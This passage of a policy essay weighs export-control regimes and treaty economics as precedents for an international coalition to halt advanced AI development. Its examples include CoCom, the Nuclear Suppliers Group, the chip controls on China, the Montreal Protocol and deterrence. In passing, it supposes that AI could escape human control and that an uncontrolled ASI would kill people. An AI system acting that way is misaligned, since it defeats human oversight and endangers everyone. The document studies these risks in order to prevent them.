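All members had to agree before CoCom could add an item to its control list, remove one or allow a sale as an exception. In 1977 governments submitted 1,087 requests for exceptions, and CoCom rejected 31 of them. The United States objected in 30 of those 31, although its own companies had made over a third of the year's requests. Companies had little reason to apply for sales they expected CoCom to refuse, so the low rejection rate does not prove that the controls were lax. But the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, much faster than prices. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan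 in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

Requiring unanimity made sense for adding items to the control list, since a member that disagreed with a control was unlikely to enforce it, but it worked badly for removing items. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) noted that one objection could keep an item on the list even when the other members no longer believed in the control. Those members might then enforce it carelessly, which would weaken the whole embargo.

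The panel considered exports through third countries the weakest link. Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, reportedly once had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 his companies bought seven large American computers, which were useful for designing microchips, and tried to send them to the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the equipment, but some of it got through.

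### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach involved submarine propellers. Navies track submarines by sound, and a more smoothly cut propeller makes less noise. CoCom therefore banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. The two-storey machines could shape propellers 30 feet across.

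King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg misled their governments. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model to a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and said they were for less sophisticated machinery. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling equipment. CoCom's list covered the machines and both companies applied for licences, but officials relied on what the exporters told them.

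The United States first complained to Japan in 1986, when most of the machines were already running in Leningrad. Japan denied the allegation. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, Japan relied on information from Toshiba to reject a second complaint. Japan admitted the violation in mid-1987, after Norway had begun a serious investigation and reports had appeared in the American press. It then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the US Congress passed its own sanctions in 1988.

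Estimates of what Toshiba Machine's two sales cost the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Tech Monitor reported that the $1 billion figure was the expected cost of developing sensors that could detect the quieter propellers. A $30 billion estimate depended mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Merton, a CIA officer, calls that claim hyperbolic in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* and adds that Defense Department officials were using the affair to argue for more submarine funding. Soviet submarines had also begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Still, even the lowest estimate is about 35 times what Toshiba Machine earned from the sales. The company kept all of the profit while the allied navies shared the damage, so supplier groups cannot leave decisions about what to sell to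 exporters.

### How much CoCom delayed the Soviet Union

American experts agreed that Soviet technology was behind the West's but disagreed about whether it was catching up. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind the West, and as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. According to the estimate, the gap had narrowed in nearly all key technologies. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) put the lag at five to ten years for most dual-use technology and found no sign that it was shrinking.

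None of these figures shows how much of the lag CoCom caused. A 1986 CIA report cited by Merton estimated that Soviet semiconductors trailed American ones by eight or nine years, but it listed export controls as only "possibly" a cause and put more blame on Soviet production and management. Another CIA report, *Soviet Computer Technology*, describes officials who restricted access to computers because they feared that opponents of the government would use them. Soviet organisations sometimes failed to use even the technology they could buy. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

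The embargo also leaked heavily. A KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell passed on Soviet reports about the collection of foreign technology. According to these reports, Soviet collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that Western export controls covered about 70% of the items they acquired. The officials who wrote the reports may have exaggerated their success.

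But acquiring an advanced product did not let the Soviet Union manufacture it. The National Academies panel pointed out that American companies needed a lot of time and care to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with all the machinery and instructions. Copying a microchip without that help was much harder, so the loss of a few chips mattered little. The exception was machinery that makes large quantities of other hardware, such as the Toshiba machines. The panel called this keystone equipment. Its reasoning suggests that suppliers should guard the machines that make chips even more carefully than the chips.

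Copying may have held the Soviet Union back too. Its engineers based a major family of computers on IBM designs that American customers were already using, so they began each generation behind. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls during the 1960s changed Soviet technology policy. Moscow also lobbied hard against the embargo, which suggests that the embargo had some effect. CoCom probably lengthened a lag that the Soviet economy would have had anyway, but nobody has shown by how many years.

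### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the next year and published common rules in 1978. This group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, included both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start. They were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The group is therefore a better precedent than CoCom for controls that the United States and China would run together.

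Members agreed to sell certain nuclear goods only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections and promised not to use the goods to make an explosive. They also agreed to be especially careful about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. France had already dropped plans to sell South Korea a plutonium separation plant, and in 1978 it abandoned a similar sale to Pakistan, both times under American pressure.

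The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list covered only goods made for nuclear work, so Iraq could buy ordinary industrial machinery for its weapons programme during the 1980s. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods. A member that refuses to sell something on that list now notifies the others, and they consult that member before approving an essentially identical sale.

Competing interests still limit the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. The group was created in response to an Indian nuclear test. But in 2008 the United States wanted closer ties with India and persuaded the other members to exempt India from the rule that buyers must accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. China joined in 2004 and kept building reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept such inspections either. China said it had promised the reactors before joining.

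### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a country outside the group could get the technology and then sell it. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took home designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European companies, often choosing parts that export lists did not cover. When Britain restricted the electrical inverters that drive centrifuges, Pakistani buyers ordered components to build their own inverters.

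From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received designs for a nuclear warhead. The network used traders in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia, both in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It also divided the work so that some manufacturers could plausibly say they did not know what they were making.

The group's controls had slowed Pakistan's programme and made it more expensive, but once Pakistan had mastered centrifuges, the group could no longer be sure of controlling every supplier. In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on television, the UN Security Council required every state to adopt export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but many states have been slow to do so.

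### Stopping shipments at sea

In December 2002, Spanish forces acting on an American request stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States had no legal grounds to keep the missiles, so it let the ship go. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an informal arrangement for intercepting weapons of mass destruction and the goods needed to make them. Participants agree to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, and to consider letting other countries board ships that fly their flags. The PSI gives them no new right to stop foreign ships on the high seas. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but China has not.

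Supporters of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) most often cite the case of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship that was carrying centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's network to Libya in October 2003. American and British intelligence tracked the cargo, and the German government asked the owner to send the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers. Senior members of the Bush administration credited the PSI with the seizure. John Wolf, who had been in charge of nonproliferation at the US State Department, later said that the operation was part of a separate effort against Khan's network.

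The four governments involved had all joined the PSI, which may have made them quicker to cooperate. But they could have diverted the ship without it, because the ship's owner agreed. Participants disclose few of their interceptions, so if the PSI didn't contribute to this one, there is little public evidence that it works. The governments needed the intelligence whether or not the PSI helped. Even with that intelligence, the searchers missed a container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya a few months later.

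### Why AI chips are easier to control than centrifuges

The fewer suppliers a product has, the fewer governments have to agree to withhold it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would make access to the chips conditional on accepting common rules.

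The table shows the main chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can deny everyone else access. MIRI lists the same suppliers when it argues that a coalition could succeed without including every country.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
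| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | A prototype, which Reuters reported in December 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT |

A country that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has, but MIRI expects them to wear out and become obsolete. A bomb programme that has already enriched enough uranium doesn't face this problem. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck.

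### The controls on China since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers would have lost business for little purpose if their Dutch and Japanese competitors had kept selling to China, so the United States pressed both governments to join. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced machines followed in September. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China.

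China used the delay to stockpile machines. Chinese customers accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. Chipmakers can run these older machines for many years, and SMIC used such machines to make the advanced processor in a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023.

The first American rules also left a gap. They restricted only chips that both computed and exchanged data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China, a version of the H100 with slower connections. It built to the limit in the rules, as the navies had done with their 10,000-ton cruisers. Washington banned the chip's export to China a year later.

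Other chips reached China by deception. A Chinese company ordered chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that turned out to be for Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply. As in the Toshiba case, the supplier learned the real purpose of the order too late. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the main components for its AI processors in this way. Smuggled chips cannot be counted directly, so estimates of their number are rough. The Center for a New American Security, another research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

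The United States has since relaxed part of its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 but has much more memory, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case and capped shipments to China at half the number of the same chips sold in the United States. The Chinese government wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and was slow to let them buy the H200. The US government continued to bar sales of Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips to China.

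Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was little clarity or agreement about what the export controls on China were for. A policy meant to slow China's military would treat sales of H200 chips differently from one meant to keep China dependent on American products. Without an agreed aim, it is hard to say whether the controls have worked.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

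China has much less computing capacity than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China had 15%, though it had identified only a small share of the world's clusters. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without export controls.

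The effect on models has been smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 took roughly a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model from the American company Meta, and did about as well or better on many tests. DeepSeek had bought its chips legally, so the result partly reflects the gap in the first rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese models were an estimated six months or so behind in late 2025, which also suggests a limited effect.

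These results are compatible because a developer with fewer chips can still train a good model if it uses them efficiently, even though it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The controls may therefore have deprived China of a lot of computing capacity but delayed its most advanced models by only a few months. Such a short delay would be a poor result for a coalition that wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all.

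### Toner's objection and MIRI's reply

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that falling costs will defeat any long-term attempt to keep a given AI capability from spreading. The first model with a new ability may need one of the world's largest data centres, but other developers can soon match it much more cheaply. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Governments could at first monitor the mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would get more intrusive and less effective every year.

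She would use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it, for example by repairing vulnerable computer systems and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. She accepts limited controls that lengthen this buffer. Her objection is to controls meant to keep AI from criminals and terrorists who would misuse it. She exempts controls on the most advanced systems from this objection, and finds chip controls more realistic there. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough against AI that escapes human control.

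In its essay on coalitions, MIRI largely agrees with her. It has little hope of avoiding disaster if the frontier keeps advancing, so it wants to stop frontier development. Others could not then copy a dangerous model more cheaply, because nobody would have built the first one.

That answers the objection only if research stops too, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a model for the first time as well as to copy one. If ASI would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods (an invented figure), a holdout with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 64 years to build it. After five years in which the compute required fell by two-thirds a year, the same chips could do it in a little over three months. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to one-third a year over those five years, the chips would still need more than eight years.

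MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could in the extreme cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. Its proposed agreement would also forbid members' citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, and discourage researchers from moving to countries outside the agreement. Khan's career is a reason to take the risk of people spreading knowledge seriously, since he brought Pakistan much of what it needed to enrich uranium, some of it memorized and some in his luggage.

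### Bringing China inside the controls

Current chip controls target China. In MIRI's proposed coalition, the United States and its partners would have to let China have chips for permitted uses, and China would have to restrict its own exports. Governments have changed the target of an embargo before. During the Korean War, CoCom members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a difference they ended in 1957. By 1985, they were speeding up approvals for exports to China while keeping strict controls on the Soviet Union. The Hoover Institution notes that about forty years later, the United States had adopted its toughest export controls on China so far.

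The change in the 1980s was easier because China and the West both opposed the Soviet Union, and CoCom did not need China to enforce anything. An AI coalition would need Chinese officials to block sales by Huawei and SMIC to other countries, even to friendly governments offering good prices. The rules against undercutting would have to bind both sides, because if Washington refused to sell chips to a third country and Beijing then approved a sale of Chinese chips, American companies would soon object to losing business.

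The existing controls have also made China's membership more important. They gave Chinese companies a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers, and if those companies succeed, China could supply any country outside the coalition, much as Pakistan supplied centrifuge technology to others after mastering it. China also has its own chokepoints. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which many electronic products and machines require, and it suspended them only as part of a truce in which the United States suspended some of its own restrictions. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close partners would control both supply chains, and MIRI thinks it would then be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI chips.

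## How other states are brought in and costs are shared

Export controls can slow a state outside the coalition, but members have less to guard against if that state joins. Many states will be tempted to stay out, since a halt in dangerous AI development protects them whether or not they contribute. Economists have studied this free riding most closely in environmental treaties, where each country would like the others to cut pollution.

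### Why states stay out

No world government exists to enforce treaties, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. The economist Scott Barrett called such treaties self-enforcing, and in 1994 he modelled how many members they could have. In a simple version of his model, n identical states each choose an amount of restraint, q. Each unit of restraint by any state is worth b to every state. A state's restraint costs it cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

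A state acting alone adds restraint, q, until the cost of the next unit, cq, equals the benefit to itself, b, so it stops at q = b/c. A coalition of m members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member adds more restraint, up to q = mb/c.

Measured in units of b²/c, each member gains m² from the members' combined restraint and pays m²/2 for its own. If it leaves, the other m − 1 members cut back to (m − 1)b/c each. That still gives it (m − 1)², and its own smaller effort adds a net 1/2. The outsiders' restraint is the same either way. So a member stays only if

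m²/2 ≥ (m − 1)² + 1/2,

which simplifies to (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0. At most three states stay in voluntarily, and with three, each is indifferent between staying and leaving. The values of b and c make no difference. If restraint becomes more valuable, members do more of it, and the temptation to leave grows at the same rate.

With ten states, the payoffs in units of b²/c are as follows.

| | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
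|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 9.5 |
| Three members | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Nine members | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| All ten | 50 | – |

Every state is about five times better off if all ten join than if none do. But a state that stays out alone gets a payoff of 81.5, so the others can keep it in only by penalizing outsiders by at least 31.5. The penalty needed to bring in one more state rises as the coalition grows, from 1.5 for the fourth member to 31.5 for the tenth.

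Real treaties are much larger than this. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives an average of 25 countries for environmental agreements. One reason is that many require very little of their members. Barrett's review of existing treaties, cited in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), found very few that got countries to do significantly more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few had outside penalties, such as trade restrictions.

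Harstad has another explanation. Environmental treaties usually limit pollution but let each member decide how much to invest in clean technology. A member that invests heavily can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it later, so members invest little when the next negotiation is near. If a member drops out, the rest sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Investment then falls, which also hurts the state that left.

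The limit of three also depends on the assumptions. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a different version of the problem and found that three countries can sometimes be too many to cooperate, while in other cases 200 is few enough. For AI, the simple model is fairly encouraging about an agreement between two equal states, which needs no penalty, but much less encouraging about getting more states to join.

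### When one defector can ruin everyone

In the ten-state example, restraint by nine states protects the tenth very well. If MIRI is right about ASI, their restraint can't protect a tenth state that defects and builds an uncontrolled ASI, because the ASI would kill that state's people along with everyone else.

Suppose the defector would count such a catastrophe as a loss of 500 units, ten times what it gets when all ten join. Defecting gains it 31.5 units, so it should defect only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 6.3%. A government that puts the chance at 10% will stay in without any penalty, but one that puts it at 2% expects to lose only 10 units, so the others still need a penalty of 21.5 to keep it in.

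Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar for two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only one of the two strategies, racing and restraint, that is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone. When the risk is high, only restraint is an equilibrium. In between, either can be, so a lot depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

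*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it measures the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. On those numbers, a state that was sure to win would have an expected gain of zero from racing if that cost were about 5.7 times that value (0.85/0.15). In the full model, whether racing is worthwhile also depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, and how sure the two states are that ASI is possible. In some cases the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake.

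These models depend on how dangerous governments think ASI is. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that concern is rising, but public opinion polls are weak evidence of what the US or Chinese government will do.

It would also help to know where the danger begins. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that treaties can easily keep countries away from a catastrophic threshold if they know exactly where it is and the benefits of avoiding it are high enough. Uncertainty about its location normally makes cooperation collapse. The experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* had the same result with human participants, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm to cooperation. Nobody wants to take a step that they know will cause disaster, but when the threshold is uncertain,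 each step adds only a little risk, and most of that risk falls on others.

Nobody knows the threshold for ASI, but the MIRI draft's training limit gives members a definite line to agree on. However, the limit is below what the leading models of 2025 used, so every government would know that slightly exceeding it was probably harmless.

States with no advanced AI companies cannot cause the catastrophe by themselves, so fear of it gives them little reason to pay for inspectors, police chip smuggling or turn away a company that wants to build a data centre. The coalition has to offer them benefits or threaten them with penalties.

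### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that nearly every country joined. It required members to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Without a penalty for staying out, a country could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them too. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was making the same cuts, but then it gained nothing by staying out.

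A trade ban by a few small countries would not have worried other states, so the treaty took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals.

The ten-state example shows why such a threshold helps. Suppose the treaty fixes each member's restraint at 10b/c, so the others no longer relax theirs when one state leaves. A state that joins then loses 40.5 units more than it gains from its own restraint, whatever the others do. If each member's trade ban makes an outsider lose 6 units, six members can impose a loss of only 36, which is too little to make a seventh state join. Seven can impose a loss of 42, which is enough to keep any member of a group of eight from leaving, and the remaining two states would want to join as well. If the treaty binds nobody until eight have ratified, no state has to restrain itself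 before enough others have committed. A 2025 plan for states other than the United States and China to form an AI coalition follows the same reasoning. It would take effect only when its signatories had 20% of the world's GDP and population.

Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

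It is hard to say how much the trade bans contributed to this, since the treaty also had cheap substitutes, money and good science behind it. An American government analysis at the time found that the United States would gain far more from the cuts than it spent, even if it acted alone. A halt to advanced AI would cost much more, and ASI has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals.

### Climate clubs

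Nordhaus asked whether a trade penalty could do the same for climate change, where the cuts are more expensive. In his climate club, members agree on a minimum price that polluters must pay for each ton of carbon dioxide and put a tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He tested four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10% in a model that divides the world into 15 regions.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all regions join | Tariff needed for nearly the full benefit |
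|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | About 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Not reached at 10% |

In Nordhaus's model, no country joined the coalition at any carbon price without a tariff on non-members. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalty. When Nordhaus started the model with the protocol's original members, the coalition collapsed every time.

Nordhaus calculates that if the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries are in the club and there is no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off joining. But $36.7 billion of that comes from taxing imports from countries still outside, and this gain would shrink as they joined. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate.

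The $100 row is the worrying one for AI. As the club demands more, the cost of joining rises steeply, but the tariff costs outsiders the same. Most countries then prefer to pay the tariff, and few join the club and charge it. At some tariff rates, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target. If governments expect to get rich from ASI, joining a ban on it would be very costly for them, and a tariff of a few per cent would not persuade them.

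Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, repeated the exercise with trade penalties derived from theory. Their club achieved between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in carbon emissions, depending on whether the European Union founded it alone, with the United States, or with the United States and China. Ordinary carbon taxes at the border achieved only 3.4% of that cut, because they tax the carbon in traded goods and do not punish a country for staying out.

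These results all come from models. Governments have not yet tried a climate club with real penalties. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes one that would start with willing countries. Staying out would become more costly as others joined, as it did with the Montreal Protocol.

### The promise of peaceful nuclear technology

The NPT relied more on rewards. Members remained free to use peaceful nuclear technology and promised to share equipment and knowledge for power, medicine and farming. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

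Article V of the treaty promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, but nobody ever claimed them. A coalition that promises its members a share of future AI benefits could likewise find that it has offered something worthless, since it may not know which benefits will matter in twenty years.

Some rewards for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can also help members build bombs, because enrichment can produce material for both reactors and weapons. Iran built its enrichment plants as an NPT member and defended them as part of its right to peaceful technology. A reward can also give states less reason to join if outsiders get it anyway, as India did when a 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules gave it access to civilian nuclear trade.

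It is hard to know how many states the bargain persuaded. Most members had no serious plans for a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. The states that did want one usually feared a particular enemy, and reactors did not protect them from it.

### Guarantees and threats of abandonment

A state that fears its neighbours may forgo nuclear weapons if a stronger ally promises to defend it. The United States made such promises to many countries, and the usual view is that these promises kept them from building nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, concludes that a promise may not be enough and that the stronger ally may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection.

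West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, as part of the deal that brought it into NATO. Its leaders still doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them, and in 1957–58 they secretly discussed a joint nuclear project with France and Italy until de Gaulle ended it. American troops were the country's main protection against the Soviet army, so a threat to remove them was very serious. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

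South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 of its troops. American officials warned that the whole relationship was at risk if the programme continued, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. President Carter's later plan to withdraw the remaining ground troops, which he eventually dropped, made Korean leaders reconsider building a bomb. The threat to leave worked only while the Koreans believed the Americans would stay if they complied.

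The United States had less to offer Taiwan, especially after it recognised Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taipei, but Taiwan still depended on American weapons and nuclear fuel. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s, then secretly resumed it. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Because he had revealed the programme, the United States was able to make Taiwan close the reactor that could have supplied plutonium.

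The pressure succeeded in these three cases, but Britain and France were also American allies, and both built nuclear weapons. France could supply most of what it needed itself, and de Gaulle did not believe that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris. A guarantee works best on a country that depends on its protector and has no alternative.

### Who pays in an alliance

Once states have joined an alliance, they argue about how to share the costs. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why the largest member usually pays more than its share. A country with half of an alliance's wealth gets roughly half of the benefit from an extra dollar of defence, while a country with 1% of the wealth gets about a penny's worth. The small country therefore stops adding to its spending much sooner, and the protection the large one has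 already bought gives it even less reason to spend.

NATO's figures for 1964 fitted this quite well. The United States spent about 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg less than 2%. Portugal was an exception because it was fighting wars in its African colonies that had little to do with its allies. Later studies found that the pattern weakened from the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces. Those forces protect the country that owns them more than they protect its allies, so smaller members had more reason to buy their own.

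Nordhaus's model has the same logic. If each country sets its carbon price for its own benefit, that price equals its share of world output times the total damage from a ton of carbon. Together, countries then provide about 12% of the restraint the world should have, and the big economies provide most of that.

An AI coalition would probably depend heavily on the United States and China in the same way. They have the most advanced AI companies, so they would lose the most income from a halt, and they would run most of the inspections. This would be tolerable if both feared ASI enough. It would become a problem if their citizens started asking why other countries get the same safety while contributing almost nothing, as Americans have asked about NATO for decades.

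Members can agree to share the costs, but Nordhaus warns that bargaining over shares can break a coalition. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating and split them equally. Two can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. A fixed formula avoids much of this bargaining. IAEA members pay for its regular budget on a scale based mainly on national income, and the United States pays about a quarter.

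### What an AI coalition could offer

Access to approved models may be worth little as an incentive to join. During a halt, the coalition could not offer anything much better than the models that already existed, and outsiders could download many of those for free.

Chips are a better inducement, because countries need them to run models as well as to train them. Belfield's plan would make access to chips conditional on following common rules, and a new International AI Agency would check compliance. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share benefits. The plan assumes that advanced AI will keep needing huge numbers of chips, and Belfield says it would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that.

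How much the chips are worth to a member depends on what an outsider can get elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country with a $1 trillion economy would earn $12 billion a year as a member from the AI uses the coalition permits. Outside the coalition, it would earn $5 billion if nobody sold it advanced chips, so it would be $7 billion better off joining. But if a supplier outside the coalition sold it all the chips it wanted, it would earn $20 billion, and the coalition would have to make up the $8 billion difference. Doing that for twenty such countries would cost $160 billion a year, whereas the ozone fund's first budget was at most $240 million for three years. Paying other countries to show restraint would therefore be very expensive unless all the main chip suppliers were members.

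Supplying chips also carries the NPT's risk, since a member could stockpile them and use them for a banned project. The coalition could reduce this risk by renting out computing time in monitored data centres instead of shipping chips. Poorer countries might like this because they would not have to build the data centres, but others would object to depending on computers that foreigners could switch off.

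If the leading countries committed to sharing the income from permitted AI, a country that was behind would also have less reason to race. Roussel and colleagues find that two states need less fear of catastrophe to agree to pause when the winner of the race would gain less over the loser. The commitment would have to survive changes of government, and the US Congress has often withheld money that presidents promised to international bodies.

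Protection may matter most to countries with a dangerous neighbour. Japan and South Korea, for example, might worry that a halt would leave them weaker against a state that cheated. The United States could promise to defend them if they complied, as it did over nuclear weapons. This would be enough only if they valued American protection more than the military advantage they expected from their own advanced AI, and believed that the protection would still work against an enemy that had such AI.

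Nobody can make that offer to the United States or China. Neither depends on a stronger ally, and both can make or buy much of what a coalition could withhold. Each can threaten the other's trade, but the other can retaliate, as both did in 2025.

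## How a coalition deters a state from trying

A government that rewards cannot persuade may still hold back if it fears how other states would respond. Deterrence means persuading a state not to act by threatening to punish it. Defensive alliances have long relied on such threats, and since 2025 several writers have asked whether threats could also stop a state from trying to build ASI.

### What a threat needs

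A state making a threat must draw a line that the target state understands, and it must be able to see when the target crosses it. The response must hurt the target more than crossing the line would benefit it. The target must also believe that the response will come, which depends on the threatening state's weapons and its willingness to accept the consequences of responding. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the target must have no way to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and that its leaders must base their decisions on what they stand to gain and lose.

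Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forbidden project would be worth 100 units to a state if it succeeded, and that the state would lose 25 units if others stopped it. Trying is then a bad bet only if the chance that others will stop it is above 80%. To stop it, they have to notice the project, decide to act and succeed. If each of these is 80% likely, the chance of all three is only about 51%, and the loss would have to be about 95 units to make the project a bad bet.

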